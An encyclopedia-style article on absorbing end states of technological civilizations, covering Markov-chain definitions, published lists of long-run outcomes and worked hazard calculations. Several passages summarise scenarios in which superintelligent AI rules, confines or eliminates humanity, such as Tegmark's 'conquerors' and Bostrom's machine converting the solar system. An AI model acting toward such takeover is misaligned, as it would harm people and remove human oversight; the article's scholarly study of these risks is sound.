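# Absorbing end states of technological civilizations

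## What it means to reach a state and never leave it

An absorbing end state of a technological civilization is a condition that the civilization, once in it, never leaves. The term comes from probability theory, where a system in an absorbing state has zero probability of leaving it. Extinction is the plainest example. Writers on the long-term future have proposed others, including a world government that nobody can overthrow, a collapse after which the survivors never rebuild, and a spread across so many star systems that no disaster can undo it. A condition can last an extremely long time without being absorbing, and much of the argument about the far future is about which long-lasting conditions are impossible to leave.

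### Absorbing states, closed classes and metastable states

The lecture notes *Class structure* illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. A person is healthy, sick or dead. At each step a healthy person may stay healthy or fall sick, and a sick person may recover, stay sick or die. A dead person stays dead, so death is an absorbing state. The model is a Markov chain, meaning the chances of the next step depend only on the present state.

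Medical researchers use models of this kind to estimate how long patients will live. Sonnenberg and Beck (1993), in *Markov Models in Medical Decision Making*, describe a patient with an artificial heart valve who may be well, disabled or dead. They assume that a disabled patient never becomes well again, but disability is not absorbing, because the patient can still die. In everyday use, "permanent" can mean either that recovery is impossible or that the state can never be left. The difference matters for civilizations too, because survivors who can never rebuild an industrial society can still go extinct.

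A closed class is a set of states that a system can move around within but never leave. In Lancaster University's *Markov chains*, it is a class "from which there is no escape", and an absorbing state is a closed class with a single member. A civilization that collapsed, rebuilt and collapsed again without end would never be at rest, yet it would be just as trapped as a motionless one. (Textbooks also require that the system can get from any member of a class to any other. A civilization may never pass through the same condition twice, so for civilizations only the confinement matters.)

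Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that a closed system with finitely many possible states must either settle into one of them forever or start repeating itself. He does not think human history has reached that point. The species is about two hundred thousand years old, which is far too young to have run through all the states open to it.

A metastable state can look final because it lasts very long compared with the processes inside it, but it has some chance of ending. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it changes into graphite too slowly for anyone to see in a lifetime. *Methods and Conversations in (Post)Modern Thermodynamics* (Avanzini, Bilancioni and colleagues, 2023) defines a state as metastable when a system takes far longer to escape the state than to settle down within it. A memory element in a computer chip behaves this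 way. It holds a 0 or a 1 reliably until random thermal motion flips it and causes an error. *A Definition of Metastability for Markov Processes with Detailed Balance* explains that a system in such a state stays there long enough to reach a kind of pseudo-equilibrium, which people generally treat as a true equilibrium.

Avanzini and colleagues consider systems in which every state is reachable from every other. In such a system, a metastable state becomes absorbing only if all randomness is removed. Without noise, the system stays forever in whichever stable state is nearest its starting point. With any noise, however faint, it eventually leaves. In a civilization, the counterpart of noise is whatever the people in charge fail to control, such as accidents, mutinies and incompetent heirs. Reducing these only delays the exit. But a civilization may not be able to reach every state from every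 other, and whether it can is the point in dispute when someone claims that a state is permanent.

### Attractors, lock-in and existential catastrophe

Three other notions often stand in for absorption in writing about the future, and none of them is the same thing.

An attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby paths tend towards. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble, but a hard enough knock sends the marble over the rim. An absorbing state can never be left once reached, but it need not attract anything. A trapdoor in a large floor draws nobody towards it and keeps everybody who steps on it. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which argues that effects on the far future are the most important feature of present actions, uses "persistent states" where an earlier draft used "attractor states". The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of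 the paper defines persistent states as those that tend to last a long time once they come about, and gives human survival and human extinction as examples. This definition is loose, since it covers survival, which could end in any year, as well as extinction, which is permanent.

Lock-in means that a feature of the world, such as a set of values or a regime, becomes very likely to persist for a very long time. The essay *Here Are The Pathways* puts the span at centuries, millennia or longer. So lock-in is a matter of degree, and a locked-in feature may still end. Lock-in also concerns a single feature, whereas an end state is the condition of a whole civilization. Most arguments that AI could make institutions last are about lock-in in this sense.

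Calling a state absorbing means only that it has no exit, while calling it an existential catastrophe also involves a judgement of value. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential for desirable development. The definition requires both permanence and great loss. A nuclear war that broke down global civilization would be an enormous evil, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if people later rebuilt. Nor would a good world order that could never end. On Bostrom's account, even the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe, if new forms of intelligent life have by then taken over what was valuable in the old. A horribly oppressive global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even with the species fully intact.

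### What a claim of permanence leaves open

"It will last forever" is not yet a claim that anyone can assess. It needs a horizon, a grain of description and a subject.

The horizon is how long the condition is supposed to hold. Bostrom uses one hundred thousand years when he discusses extinction. Greaves and MacAskill list much longer spans: around a billion years until the Earth is no longer habitable for humans, over five billion until the Sun leaves the main phase of its life, and on the order of ten trillion until the age of stars ends. A regime that lasted ten million years would be permanent by any historian's standard, but it would take up only about one percent of the Earth's remaining habitable time.

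At the far end of that scale, known physics may bring all activity to an end. Entropy increases, stars run out of fuel, and a civilization needs usable energy even to stay as it is. Bostrom reasonably leaves such limits out of his discussion, since they would make every state with someone alive in it temporary and erase the differences between those states. For an end state of this kind, "absorbing" therefore means "no exit before that limit", while extinction is absorbing without that qualification.

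The grain of a description is how finely it divides one condition from another. Sonnenberg and Beck use two separate states for "well" patients, because a well patient with gallstones faces complications that one without a gallbladder does not. A patient who recovers from having the gallbladder removed has therefore changed state, although under a coarser description with a single "well" state, the patient has returned to the same one. The grain is harder to choose for civilizations. Bostrom uses "posthuman" for a level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition. A posthuman era might never end, even if every institution, language and body within it changes beyond recognition, though Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilization could also revert to a human condition. He similarly notes that Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy is the final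 form of government could be true even if intelligent life did not remain recognizably human.

Whether a state is permanent depends on how broadly it is defined. A state that includes every possible condition is a closed class, so a civilization can never leave it, while a state defined in enough detail does not last more than a second. A useful definition lies between these extremes and has to capture whatever the speaker cares about. "There is a large civilization among the stars" might hold for a trillion years while that civilization drifts between decency and horror, so the permanence of that state would not guarantee lasting decency.

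Whether extinction has occurred depends on who has to continue. Bostrom distinguishes two ways for the human species to go extinct: it could die out with no meaningful replacement, or it could change so much that it no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*. Both are irreversible for the species, but only the first leaves no successor. Greaves and MacAskill count as "human" any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. From here on, unless a narrower sense is stated, extinction means the end of humanity and of any descendants or successors that would continue its civilization. Two people who disagree about whether machines could permanently "replace" humanity may agree about everything that would happen and disagree only about who has to continue.

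### Three test cases

A state is absorbing only if every exit stays closed for the whole horizon, including exits that nobody has yet invented. An empire that lasts 3,000 years spans more than half of recorded history and about a hundred generations, so the people inside it know no other world. If it then ends, it was metastable, because reigns, harvests and wars came and went within it much faster than the empire itself ended. Nobody in its 2,900th year could have established whether it was absorbing. A long record is evidence that escape is slow but only weak evidence that escape is impossible, partly because exits can appear later. Sonnenberg and Beck note that the chances of moving between states may change over time, as a patient's risk of dying does with age. An empire that no army could defeat in its first two thousand years may face a new weapon in its third.

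The second case is a society that could leave its condition but never wants to. Suppose its members have the means to settle other worlds but prefer to stay at home. The definition concerns the probability of leaving, which is zero if the wish to go never arises, even if the members have working ships. But the wish could arise later. In the epidemic model, no healthy person dies directly, but a healthy person can fall sick and a sick person can die, so death is reachable from health. Similarly, if a contented society can become restless and a restless one can depart, departure is reachable from contentment. The state is absorbing only if nothing can end the contentment, including new generations, boredom, an accident or a persuasive dissenter. Bostrom raises this objection to the idea that humanity might decide to give up technological development, asking how such a policy would avoid being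 overturned over tens of thousands of years and beyond. The case also shows that a permanent state need not be a bad one, since the members of this society are content to stay.

The last case is a society that can change everything except one rule, such as a ban on raising a second army. On any fine description, the society is in a closed class made up of all the conditions in which the rule holds, rather than in an absorbing state, because everything else can still change. On a coarse description with only two states, "the rule holds" and "the rule does not hold", it is in a single absorbing state. Both descriptions are correct, but it is less clear that such a society is possible. If it can change everything else, it can change the courts, the schools, the soldiers' loyalties and the meaning of the word "army". If these can change enough, the rule will either disappear or remain in wording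 only. Otherwise, the society has more than one fixed rule, and the closed class is much smaller than the society's members think.

### The candidates

Nine conditions are candidates for absorbing end states of a technological civilization, including the five below. Extinction leaves nobody to continue the civilization. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never rebuild what they lost. Permanent stagnation is a level of technology and social complexity at which development stops for good. Under stable totalitarianism, one regime controls the whole world and outlasts revolts, rivals and the deaths of its rulers. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A benevolent singleton might keep its position because nobody has reason to remove it.

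The remaining four do not depend on a single ruler or disaster. Several independent powers with no authority above them might stay in a competition that none can safely quit. A civilization that expands across many star systems might become too widespread for any single catastrophe to destroy. Another might turn inward, towards smaller or simulated worlds, and lose interest in the rest of the universe. Machines might replace their biological makers or descend from them, and the makers would not return.

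Each end state raises the same questions about what leads into it, what leads out of it, and what would have to block each way out. After extinction, nobody is left to change course. Every other state contains people or machines that could act differently, so something has to keep preventing or dissuading them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a common objection to efforts at improving the long-run future, which is that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long enough spans. People who raise it often make an exception for extinction. If they are right, extinction is the only absorbing end state, and anyone who proposes another has to explain what would prevent a civilization from leaving it, and for how long.

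## The main lists of long-run outcomes

None of the main lists contains all nine candidates, because each writer left out whatever did not serve their purpose, such as warning of disasters or helping astronomers decide what to look for. Some lists divide the future by how advanced a civilization is, and others by who rules it, how good it is or where it lives.

### Ways to lose the future

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, lists only disasters, sorted into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth. In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity, which here means a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than present humans. In a shriek, posthumanity arises, but only in a very narrow form compared with what was possible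 and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value.

Bostrom uses capability to separate crunches from shrieks and whimpers, value to define shrieks, and speed to separate bangs from whimpers. The speed criterion gives odd results. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is metastable, and that a particle-accelerator experiment could tip it into a lower-energy state, with destruction spreading at the speed of light. Bostrom classes this as a bang. If aliens did the same thing to a future human civilization spread across galaxies, he would call it a whimper, because destroying such a large civilization would take a long time. This difference doesn't matter for permanence, since extinction is absorbing however long it takes.

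The four definitions also leave out slow extinction. A species that died out over ten thousand years through falling fertility would not have suffered a sudden disaster, survived, or become posthuman.

Some categories also overlap. A repressive world government is a crunch if it takes hold early and stops technology, and a shriek if it rules a posthuman world. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human, under both bangs and shrieks. It fits awkwardly as a bang. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing them in the process. But the machine is itself intelligent and began on Earth, so Earth-originating intelligent life has survived if the definition is read literally. In a footnote, he counts a superintelligence that merely holds humanity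 back forever as a shriek, unless the machine is so limited that it is not a form of posthumanity in its own right.

The boundaries are even less firm because two people who agree on every fact about a future could still classify it differently if their values differ. Bostrom admits that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. If a desirable future has to include most of the people now alive, even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would count as a disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then.

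Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) corrects much of this. It classifies outcomes by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could achieve. If humanity dies out before maturity, the outcome is extinction. If it survives but never gets there, the outcome is permanent stagnation. Flawed realization means reaching maturity in a form that is dismal and cannot be fixed, and subsequent ruination means reaching it with good prospects but later losing them. The classes no longer depend on how quickly an outcome arrives, and there are no gaps or overlaps between them.

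The first two classes still overlap over a long enough horizon. A society that stayed at a medieval level until the Earth became uninhabitable would fit both, because it would have survived for hundreds of millions of years without reaching maturity and then died out. The stagnation class is also broad. It includes collapse without recovery, a plateau, and endless cycles of collapse, so it groups starving survivors with a rich and comfortable world that has stopped inventing things.

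The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), distinguishes three classes: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He separates them by whether anyone is left and, if so, whether they still have a civilization. Dystopia covers all remaining outcomes that are both bad and permanent. Ord divides dystopias further by whether the inhabitants want them. Competition might produce one that nobody wants, a small group might enforce one on everybody else, or most people might desire one. His examples of the desired kind include a world that gives up technological progress for good, a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion, and a world whose people replace themselves with machines that feel nothing. Stagnation, a frozen ideology and machine successors therefore all fall into the same class. The subdivision is more useful than the class for judging permanence,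 because an enforced dystopia ends when the enforcers lose control, whereas a desired one ends only if people change their minds.

All three lists cover only catastrophes, so they leave out outcomes such as a benevolent singleton or a flourishing interstellar civilization. This is reasonable in a list of risks but a serious omission in a list of end states, which need not be bad.

### Capability and size

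In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sorts long-run outcomes by how technological capability changes over time, leaving aside their value. Capability can fall to zero (extinction), rise and fall forever within the range of the human condition (recurrent collapse), level off within that range (plateau) or rise above it (posthumanity). These four outcomes cover nearly every possible path, but Bostrom argues that cycles and plateaus become less and less likely to continue as the time horizon lengthens. The one missing case is a collapse from which the survivors never rebuild. Bostrom mentions it but doesn't list it separately because he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that spares the species but permanently prevents rebuilding.

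The four families overlap more than the graph suggests. A condition counts as posthuman if it meets any one of several tests, such as those for population size, life expectancy or control over what people see and hear. Bostrom points out that if a regime used worldwide surveillance and mind control to halt technological development, those measures might change human life so deeply that the result would itself be posthuman. That society would then be both a plateau and posthumanity. The posthuman family is also very broad, including paradises, tyrannies, galactic empires and populations that live entirely in simulated worlds.

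*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) also plots trajectories against time, but its vertical axis is an unspecified measure of a civilization's total size. It names four classes of trajectory. In a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly as it is. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. In a technological transformation trajectory, technology puts it on a fundamentally different course. In an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond its home planet. Baum and colleagues think futures outside these classes are unlikely, and that one future may belong to several, since a technological breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to settlement in space.

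This overlap was hard to avoid, because "staying level" and "shrinking" describe the shape of a line, while new technology and space travel are causes that can produce many shapes. The paper sketches growth that continues indefinitely, reaches a ceiling, stops at a fixed date or ends in a crash. The division may owe less to logic than to the fact that each class has its own scholarly tradition, from demography and economics for the status quo to astrobiology for expansion.

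A plot of total size would not distinguish a world tyranny with eight billion subjects from a world of free republics with eight billion citizens. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that plots of inequality or average well-being might look quite different. They also allow for trajectories of negative value, in which powerful technology makes the average life worse than unconsciousness. They have no separate class for machine successors, because they count as "human" any civilization that traces back to the present population, including one made up of robots.

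### Why the status quo is not a tenth candidate

Baum and colleagues include the status quo as a class of outcome but argue that it will not last. They define it as a future whose important features a present-day observer would still broadly recognize. This allows for some change, but no radical change in the state of civilization or its underlying trends.

Their first reason is that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. They doubt that the status quo would last even that long, given how often major extinction events have struck life on Earth. A civilization may also need transformative technology or a move into space to survive into the far future, and either would tend to end the status quo. They think the rapid pace of technological and social change suggests that a major transformation will come relatively soon. Finally, such transformations have happened before, with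 agriculture and again with industry.

These reasons are not equally strong. The Sun sets only a distant limit. The extinction record is a weaker guide to a species that can store food and track asteroids. Baum and colleagues concede that past upheavals may no longer apply, that civilization may be more resilient than they think, and that radical breakthroughs and space travel may never happen. They answer that people living in the status quo are at least as likely to overestimate its durability as to underestimate it. This is a fair warning about bias, but not evidence that the status quo will end.

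The authors themselves note that "status quo" can mean either that the state of civilization continues or that its trends continue. Over a few thousand years, it cannot mean both. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) quotes a calculation that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published in 1964. If energy use grew by 1 percent a year, it would equal the entire output of the Sun in 3,200 years, and that of a hundred billion such stars in 5,800. Growth on that scale would change the state of civilization, so for the present state to continue, growth has to stop, and the status quo becomes a plateau.

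### Who is in charge

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible aftermaths of the race to build superintelligent AI. They differ mainly in whether such an AI exists and how it relates to humans. It may rule them as a benevolent dictator, watch over them unseen as a protector god, work for them as an enslaved god, or keep a few of them as a zookeeper would. A gatekeeper AI does little except prevent anyone from building a second superintelligence. In three other scenarios superintelligence is never built, because a human surveillance state bans the research ("1984"), because people revert to a pre-technological life, or because they destroy themselves first.

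Some of Tegmark's twelve scenarios differ in how they come about but not in where they end. Under "conquerors", AI gets rid of humans by means they may not understand. Under "descendants", AI also replaces humans, but gives them a graceful exit, and they regard the machines as worthy children. Once the last human has died, both worlds contain only machines. The list also omits an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. Tegmark compares the scenarios by whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, whether they are in control, safe and happy, and whether anything is conscious. These questions are more informative than the scenario names, because a combination of answers that fits no scenario shows where an outcome may be missing.

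Haqq-Misra and colleagues build their scenarios from the answers to eight questions. They wanted a varied set of thousand-year futures for Earth, to give astronomers a better idea of what traces of technology to look for around other stars. Three of the questions are about society: whether resources are scarce, whether one, a few, all or none rule, and whether the social order is hierarchical or distributed. The other five are about technology, such as how far it overlaps with the living world and whether most of it is concentrated around one planet, two, several or none. The social questions allow 16 combinations of answers and the technological ones 360, which makes 5,760 in all.

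The team then scored every pair of answers within each group for consistency. A language model drafted arguments for and against each pair, and the researchers made the decisions. They discarded every combination that contained a low-scoring pair, which left 3 social and 11 technological combinations that could be paired in 33 ways. They judged that 16 of these pairings had compatible worldviews, and grouping similar technologies left ten scenarios. By the end of the thousand years, five of the ten civilizations have stopped growing, four are still growing, and one, "Ouroboros", alternates between growth and collapse. Only "Deus Ex Machina" grows fast enough to suggest interstellar expansion. Its growth comes from a machine civilization that leaves the Earth to humans.

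This method lets a reader see exactly where the researchers excluded each possibility. They began by assuming that humanity would neither go extinct nor split into new species. They then excluded rule by none because it failed the consistency test, and kept rule by one only in a hierarchical society with scarce resources, the scenario called "Big Brother is Watching". A benevolent singleton presiding over plenty is absent because they found some of its features hard to reconcile. Others would disagree; Bostrom, for instance, suggests that a singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

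Haqq-Misra and colleagues attach no probabilities to the ten scenarios, so the five stable ones do not imply a 50 percent chance of stability. They suggest that up to nine could be steady states that persist for much longer than a thousand years, but this is doubtful for those whose energy use is growing. In "Sword of Damocles", a fragile high-technology society, energy use rises by 0.35 percent a year, which would bring it to the Sun's whole output in under 8,000 years. Even the slowest-growing society, "Big Brother is Watching", would reach that level in about 24,000 years. These societies could last beyond those times only if they stopped growing or spread to other stars, so as described they are transitional.

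### Five questions behind the lists

The table below matches the seven lists against the nine candidates. Each entry is the class in that list that fits the candidate most closely, and a dash means the list has no class for it. Where a list covers only disasters, the entry assumes a bad version of the candidate.

| Candidate | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2009 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord | Baum and colleagues | Tegmark | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
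|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | bang, whimper | extinction | extinction, subsequent ruination | extinction | catastrophe | self-destruction | – |
| Unrecoverable collapse | crunch | – | permanent stagnation | collapse | catastrophe | reversion | Living with the Land |
| Permanent stagnation | crunch | plateau | permanent stagnation | dystopia | status quo | gatekeeper | Golden Age |
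| Stable totalitarianism | crunch, shriek | plateau, posthumanity | permanent stagnation, flawed realization | dystopia | – | 1984 | Big Brother is Watching |
| Benevolent singleton | – | posthumanity | – | – | – | benevolent dictator, protector god | – |
| Locked-in competition | whimper | posthumanity | flawed realization | dystopia | – | – | Wild West |
| Expansion across space | – | posthumanity | – | – | astronomical | – | Deus Ex Machina |
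| Retreat inward | shriek | posthumanity | flawed realization | dystopia | technological transformation | – | – |
| Machine successors | bang, shriek | posthumanity | flawed realization | dystopia | technological transformation | conquerors, descendants | Deus Ex Machina |

"Posthumanity" covers six of the nine candidates and "dystopia" covers five. The candidates also overlap. A world government that has crushed its rivals and halted research counts as both stable totalitarianism and permanent stagnation. A machine civilization that settles the galaxy counts as both a machine successor and an expansion across space.

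The overlaps arise because each candidate specifies only one or two of five things: whether anyone survives, how capable they are, who decides, who they are, and whether they spread. Stagnation specifies capability but leaves open who decides, while totalitarianism does the reverse. "Machine successors" specifies who the inhabitants are, but not whether they have one government or many. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026), which reports simulations of the ten scenarios, similarly classifies each one by its resources, rulers and social structure.

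The five questions are separate but not independent. If nobody survives, the other four have no answer, which is why extinction is the simplest of the candidates. A civilization also cannot spread to other stars without being highly capable. Value is not among the five, because whether a condition is good has no direct bearing on whether it can end. (It has an indirect one, since people may try harder to leave a bad condition.)

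Each answer needs its own argument for permanence. A stagnant tyranny can lose its tyrant and stay stagnant, or start inventing again under the same regime. Even if machines would never return control of the world to humans, their rulers might change, or they might spread beyond one planet.

A list of end states can also omit stagnation and dystopia. Suppose a Markov chain has states for a preindustrial society, an industrial one, one that can wreck itself, one settled on several planets and one settled around several stars, plus extinction. A stagnant or tyrannical society is then one that has not yet reached other stars, and it counts as extinct if it has still not left the solar system when the Sun dies. This leaves two end states, extinction and interstellar settlement.

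This simplification is sensible if the main concern is whether civilization becomes interstellar. But it assumes that an interstellar civilization is safe from every disaster, and it counts a tyranny that has spread to many stars as a success. A regime that kept humanity on Earth for a billion years would appear in such a model only as a lower chance of moving on at each step.

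## The mathematics of permanence

When a Markov chain has two end states, such as extinction and a lasting interstellar civilization, a little algebra gives the probability that a civilization finishes in each. The same algebra shows how small a flaw can make a permanent state temporary.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A civilization is modern, collapsed, secure or extinct, and each step lasts a century. "Secure" means that nothing can destroy the civilization or push it back. The table gives the chance of each condition at the end of a century, given the condition at the start.

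| At the start | Modern | Collapsed | Secure | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Collapsed | 10% | 89% | 0% | 1% |
| Secure | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Extinct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Let m be the chance that a modern civilization eventually becomes secure, and c the chance that a collapsed one does. In the coming century, a modern civilization has a 3% chance of becoming secure at once. It has a 5% chance of collapsing, after which its prospects are c. It has a 90% chance of staying modern, and its prospects are then still m, because a Markov chain takes no account of how long a state has already lasted. The 2% chance of extinction adds nothing. This gives

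m = 0.90m + 0.05c + 0.03.

By the same reasoning, a collapsed civilization's prospects are

c = 0.89c + 0.10m.

The second equation simplifies to c = (10/11)m. Substituting this into the first gives m = 0.55 and c = 0.50. A modern civilization therefore has a 55% chance of ending secure and a 45% chance of ending extinct, and a collapsed one has an even chance of each. Collapse lowers the chance of ending secure by only five percentage points because a collapsed civilization is ten times as likely to recover as to go extinct in any given century.

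If the secure state instead has a 0.1% chance per century of slipping back to the modern state, extinction is the only absorbing state, and every civilization eventually reaches it. Before dying out, a civilization starting in the modern state goes through an average of about 1.2 secure periods, which last 1,000 centuries each on average, and 2.2 periods outside the secure state, which last about 27. Extinction therefore takes about 1,280 centuries on average. The two versions of the model would look almost identical over the first thousand years, but the chance of lasting forever falls from 55% to zero.

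### When the hazards have a finite sum

A state's hazard is its chance of ending in a given century if it has survived until then. If the hazard is above zero and never shrinks, the state will eventually end, with probability 1. More generally, let the hazard be h1 in the first century, h2 in the second and so on, with each value below 1. The chance of lasting n centuries is (1 − h1)(1 − h2)...(1 − hn). The state has a positive chance of lasting forever if, and only if, the sum h1 + h2 + h3 + ... is finite.

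Each factor 1 − h is at most e^(−h), so the whole product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some century add up to less than one half, so a civilization that reaches that century has a better than even chance of never failing afterward. The chance of reaching it is positive because it is the product of finitely many positive numbers, so the chance of surviving forever is also positive.

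A state with a constant hazard of 0.1% per century has about a 0.005% chance of surviving a million years. If the hazard instead starts at 10% and halves every century, the hazards sum to only 20%, and the state has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Such a state is not strictly absorbing, since it can end, but after ten centuries the remaining hazards sum to only about 0.02%.

A falling hazard does not by itself make a state permanent. Suppose the hazard is 10% in the first century, half that in the second, a third of the original 10% in the third, and so on. The sum grows without limit, so the state is certain to end eventually. Yet it has about a 37% chance of lasting a million years and a 6% chance of lasting a hundred trillion, by which time the last stars are expected to have burned out. The chance of surviving to a given date depends on the total hazard up to that date, and a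 state that is mathematically certain to end may still outlast the physical conditions for life.

### Bostrom's case against endless cycles and plateaus

Bostrom relies on the same finite-sum condition, with cycles in place of centuries, when he argues that a pattern of collapse and rebuilding cannot go on forever. His first premise is that every cycle has some chance of being the last, because it could end in extinction or lead to posthumanity. His second is that this chance does not fall towards zero fast enough for its sum over all cycles to be finite. If both premises hold, it follows that the pattern ends with probability one.

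Bostrom supports the first premise by arguing that an endless cycle would need a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism". The cause of collapse would have to strike every advanced civilization, including those that knew about it and tried to prevent it, yet never be strong enough to kill off the species. This argument is persuasive because successive civilizations would differ in their institutions, populations and luck, and it is hard to see why none of them would have even a small chance of escaping the cycle.

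The second premise needs more support than he gives it. Each cycle might use up fuels and ores that later ones need, so the chance of an upward escape could shrink with every attempt. But scarcity would not prevent extinction, and natural disasters alone would keep it possible. So the cycle ends, though perhaps in extinction and perhaps not soon. If each cycle took 10,000 years and had a 1% chance of being the last, the pattern would continue for a million years on average.

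Bostrom extends the argument to plateaus, but allows that they may have "a bit more staying power". A civilization that keeps collapsing has to rebuild under new conditions each time, and each attempt could turn out differently. A plateau could be completely static, for example under a stable political system with great powers of surveillance. Such a system could keep reducing the chance of change for as long as it exists, which the second premise rules out. Any hazard makes a plateau less likely to survive as the timeframe grows, but the decline may level off. In the halving example, nearly all of the 19% chance of failure falls within the first few centuries, and the next billion years add almost nothing. A long timeframe is therefore not enough to show that a plateau must end, because the hazard also has to stay high enough.

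### Unknown hazards and long-lived survivors

An estimated hazard can fall even when the real one never changes. Suppose a civilization's hazard is either 10% or 0.1% per century, and an observer considers the two equally likely. The expected hazard for the first century is about 5%. If the civilization lasts twenty centuries, the observer should think the higher figure much less likely, because most civilizations with that hazard would already have ended. The expected hazard is then about 1.2%, and after fifty centuries it is about 0.15%.

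The same ambiguity has arisen over AI agents. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, and later analyses seemed to find that the hazard declines as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that success rates across many different tasks cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, would produce the same apparent decline. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by running an agent on the same task repeatedly, but they cannot rerun human history.

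This kind of decline also cannot make a state permanent. If the hazard is constant but unknown, the chance of lasting forever is the chance that the hazard is exactly zero. Suppose an observer treats every value between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), and the expected hazard in the next century, given survival so far, is 1/(n + 2). This estimate falls towards zero, but too slowly for its sum over all centuries to be finite. The end is certain, but the average lifetime is infinite because hazards close to zero give extremely long lifetimes.

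Long survival can look like permanence for another reason. In the second version of the worked example, where security can fail, every civilization eventually dies out. But those that have already lasted a very long time settle into a stable mix of about 97% secure, 2% modern and 1% collapsed, which stays the same for as long as any remain. Mathematicians call this mix a quasi-stationary distribution. These survivors go extinct at a steady rate of about 0.044% per century, compared with 2% in the first century of a modern civilization. They have about 2,250 centuries left on average, however long they have already lasted.

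### Attempts to put numbers on the long run

Few estimates are available to replace invented hazard rates. One continuous-time Markov model, in which a catastrophe can happen at any moment, converts the chances that Ord's *The Precipice* gives for each catastrophe over the next hundred years into yearly rates. His one in thirty for engineered pandemics becomes a constant 0.034% a year, while his one in ten for AI becomes a rate that grows exponentially. Together, the risks add up to about an 18% chance of catastrophe within the century. Eliminating nuclear war, to which Ord gives a 0.1% chance, lowers the total by only about 0.08 percentage points, because in some of the cases where nuclear war is prevented, another catastrophe happens instead.

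The mean time to catastrophe in this model is about 194 years. The first century can contribute at most 100 of those years, so the figure depends heavily on what happens afterward. Ord's estimates cover only the first hundred years, and the model assumes that the rate for AI stays constant after that. If all the rates instead dropped to zero after the first century, the same estimates would give an 82% chance that a catastrophe never happens, and the mean time would be infinite.

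A deeper objection is that the model treats degrees of belief as rates. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% may mean that every century carries a 10% chance of disaster, which makes the chance of surviving ten centuries about 35%. Or they may mean that there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is fatal and a 90% chance that it is harmless. A world that survived its arrival would then face no further risk from it, and the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 90%. Ord's estimates include uncertainty of this second kind, so treating them as fixed rates makes the risk accumulate too quickly.

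In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses a rate to measure how long a difference made today will last. His main example is whether the part of the universe within human reach contains an intelligent civilization. A later catastrophe could erase this difference by destroying a civilization that people today had saved. If humanity had died out, a new civilization could also erase it by arising from another species on Earth or arriving from another star. Tarsney combines both kinds of event into a single rate r, so the chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−rt). On this account, intelligent life could reappear after human extinction, even though the extinction itself is irreversible.

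Tarsney then asks how low r would have to be for a million dollars spent on reducing existential risk to do more expected good than the same sum spent on public health in poor countries. He counts only benefits more than a thousand years away. If humanity spreads among the stars, r has to be below about 0.000135 a year, or one such event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays in the solar system, the threshold is about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. He chose his other numbers to be unfavorable to the case for the far future. With more generous figures for how much risk the money removes and how much value the solar system will hold, the solar system threshold rises to 0.006 a year.

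The rate remains almost unknown, partly because plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilizations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Tarsney is fairly confident that the rate is below 1% a year but sees no clear reason to exclude values as low as one in a hundred billion billion. He keeps it constant partly for simplicity and partly to avoid assumptions that favour the far future. He also notes that a century ago people could hardly have imagined today's most worrying risks, so the decline of known dangers is weak evidence that total danger will decline.

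In 2026, Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilization suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, using three kinds of model to test how much the assumed shape of the hazard matters. He calls the question deliberately ill-posed. In the first model, a dangerous period gives way to a safer one; the second is a Markov chain with several competing risks; and in the third, the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop. He fitted the models to forecasts of extinction by 2100 from a forecasting tournament, and used evidence from humanity's past survival to limit his estimate of the natural background risk.

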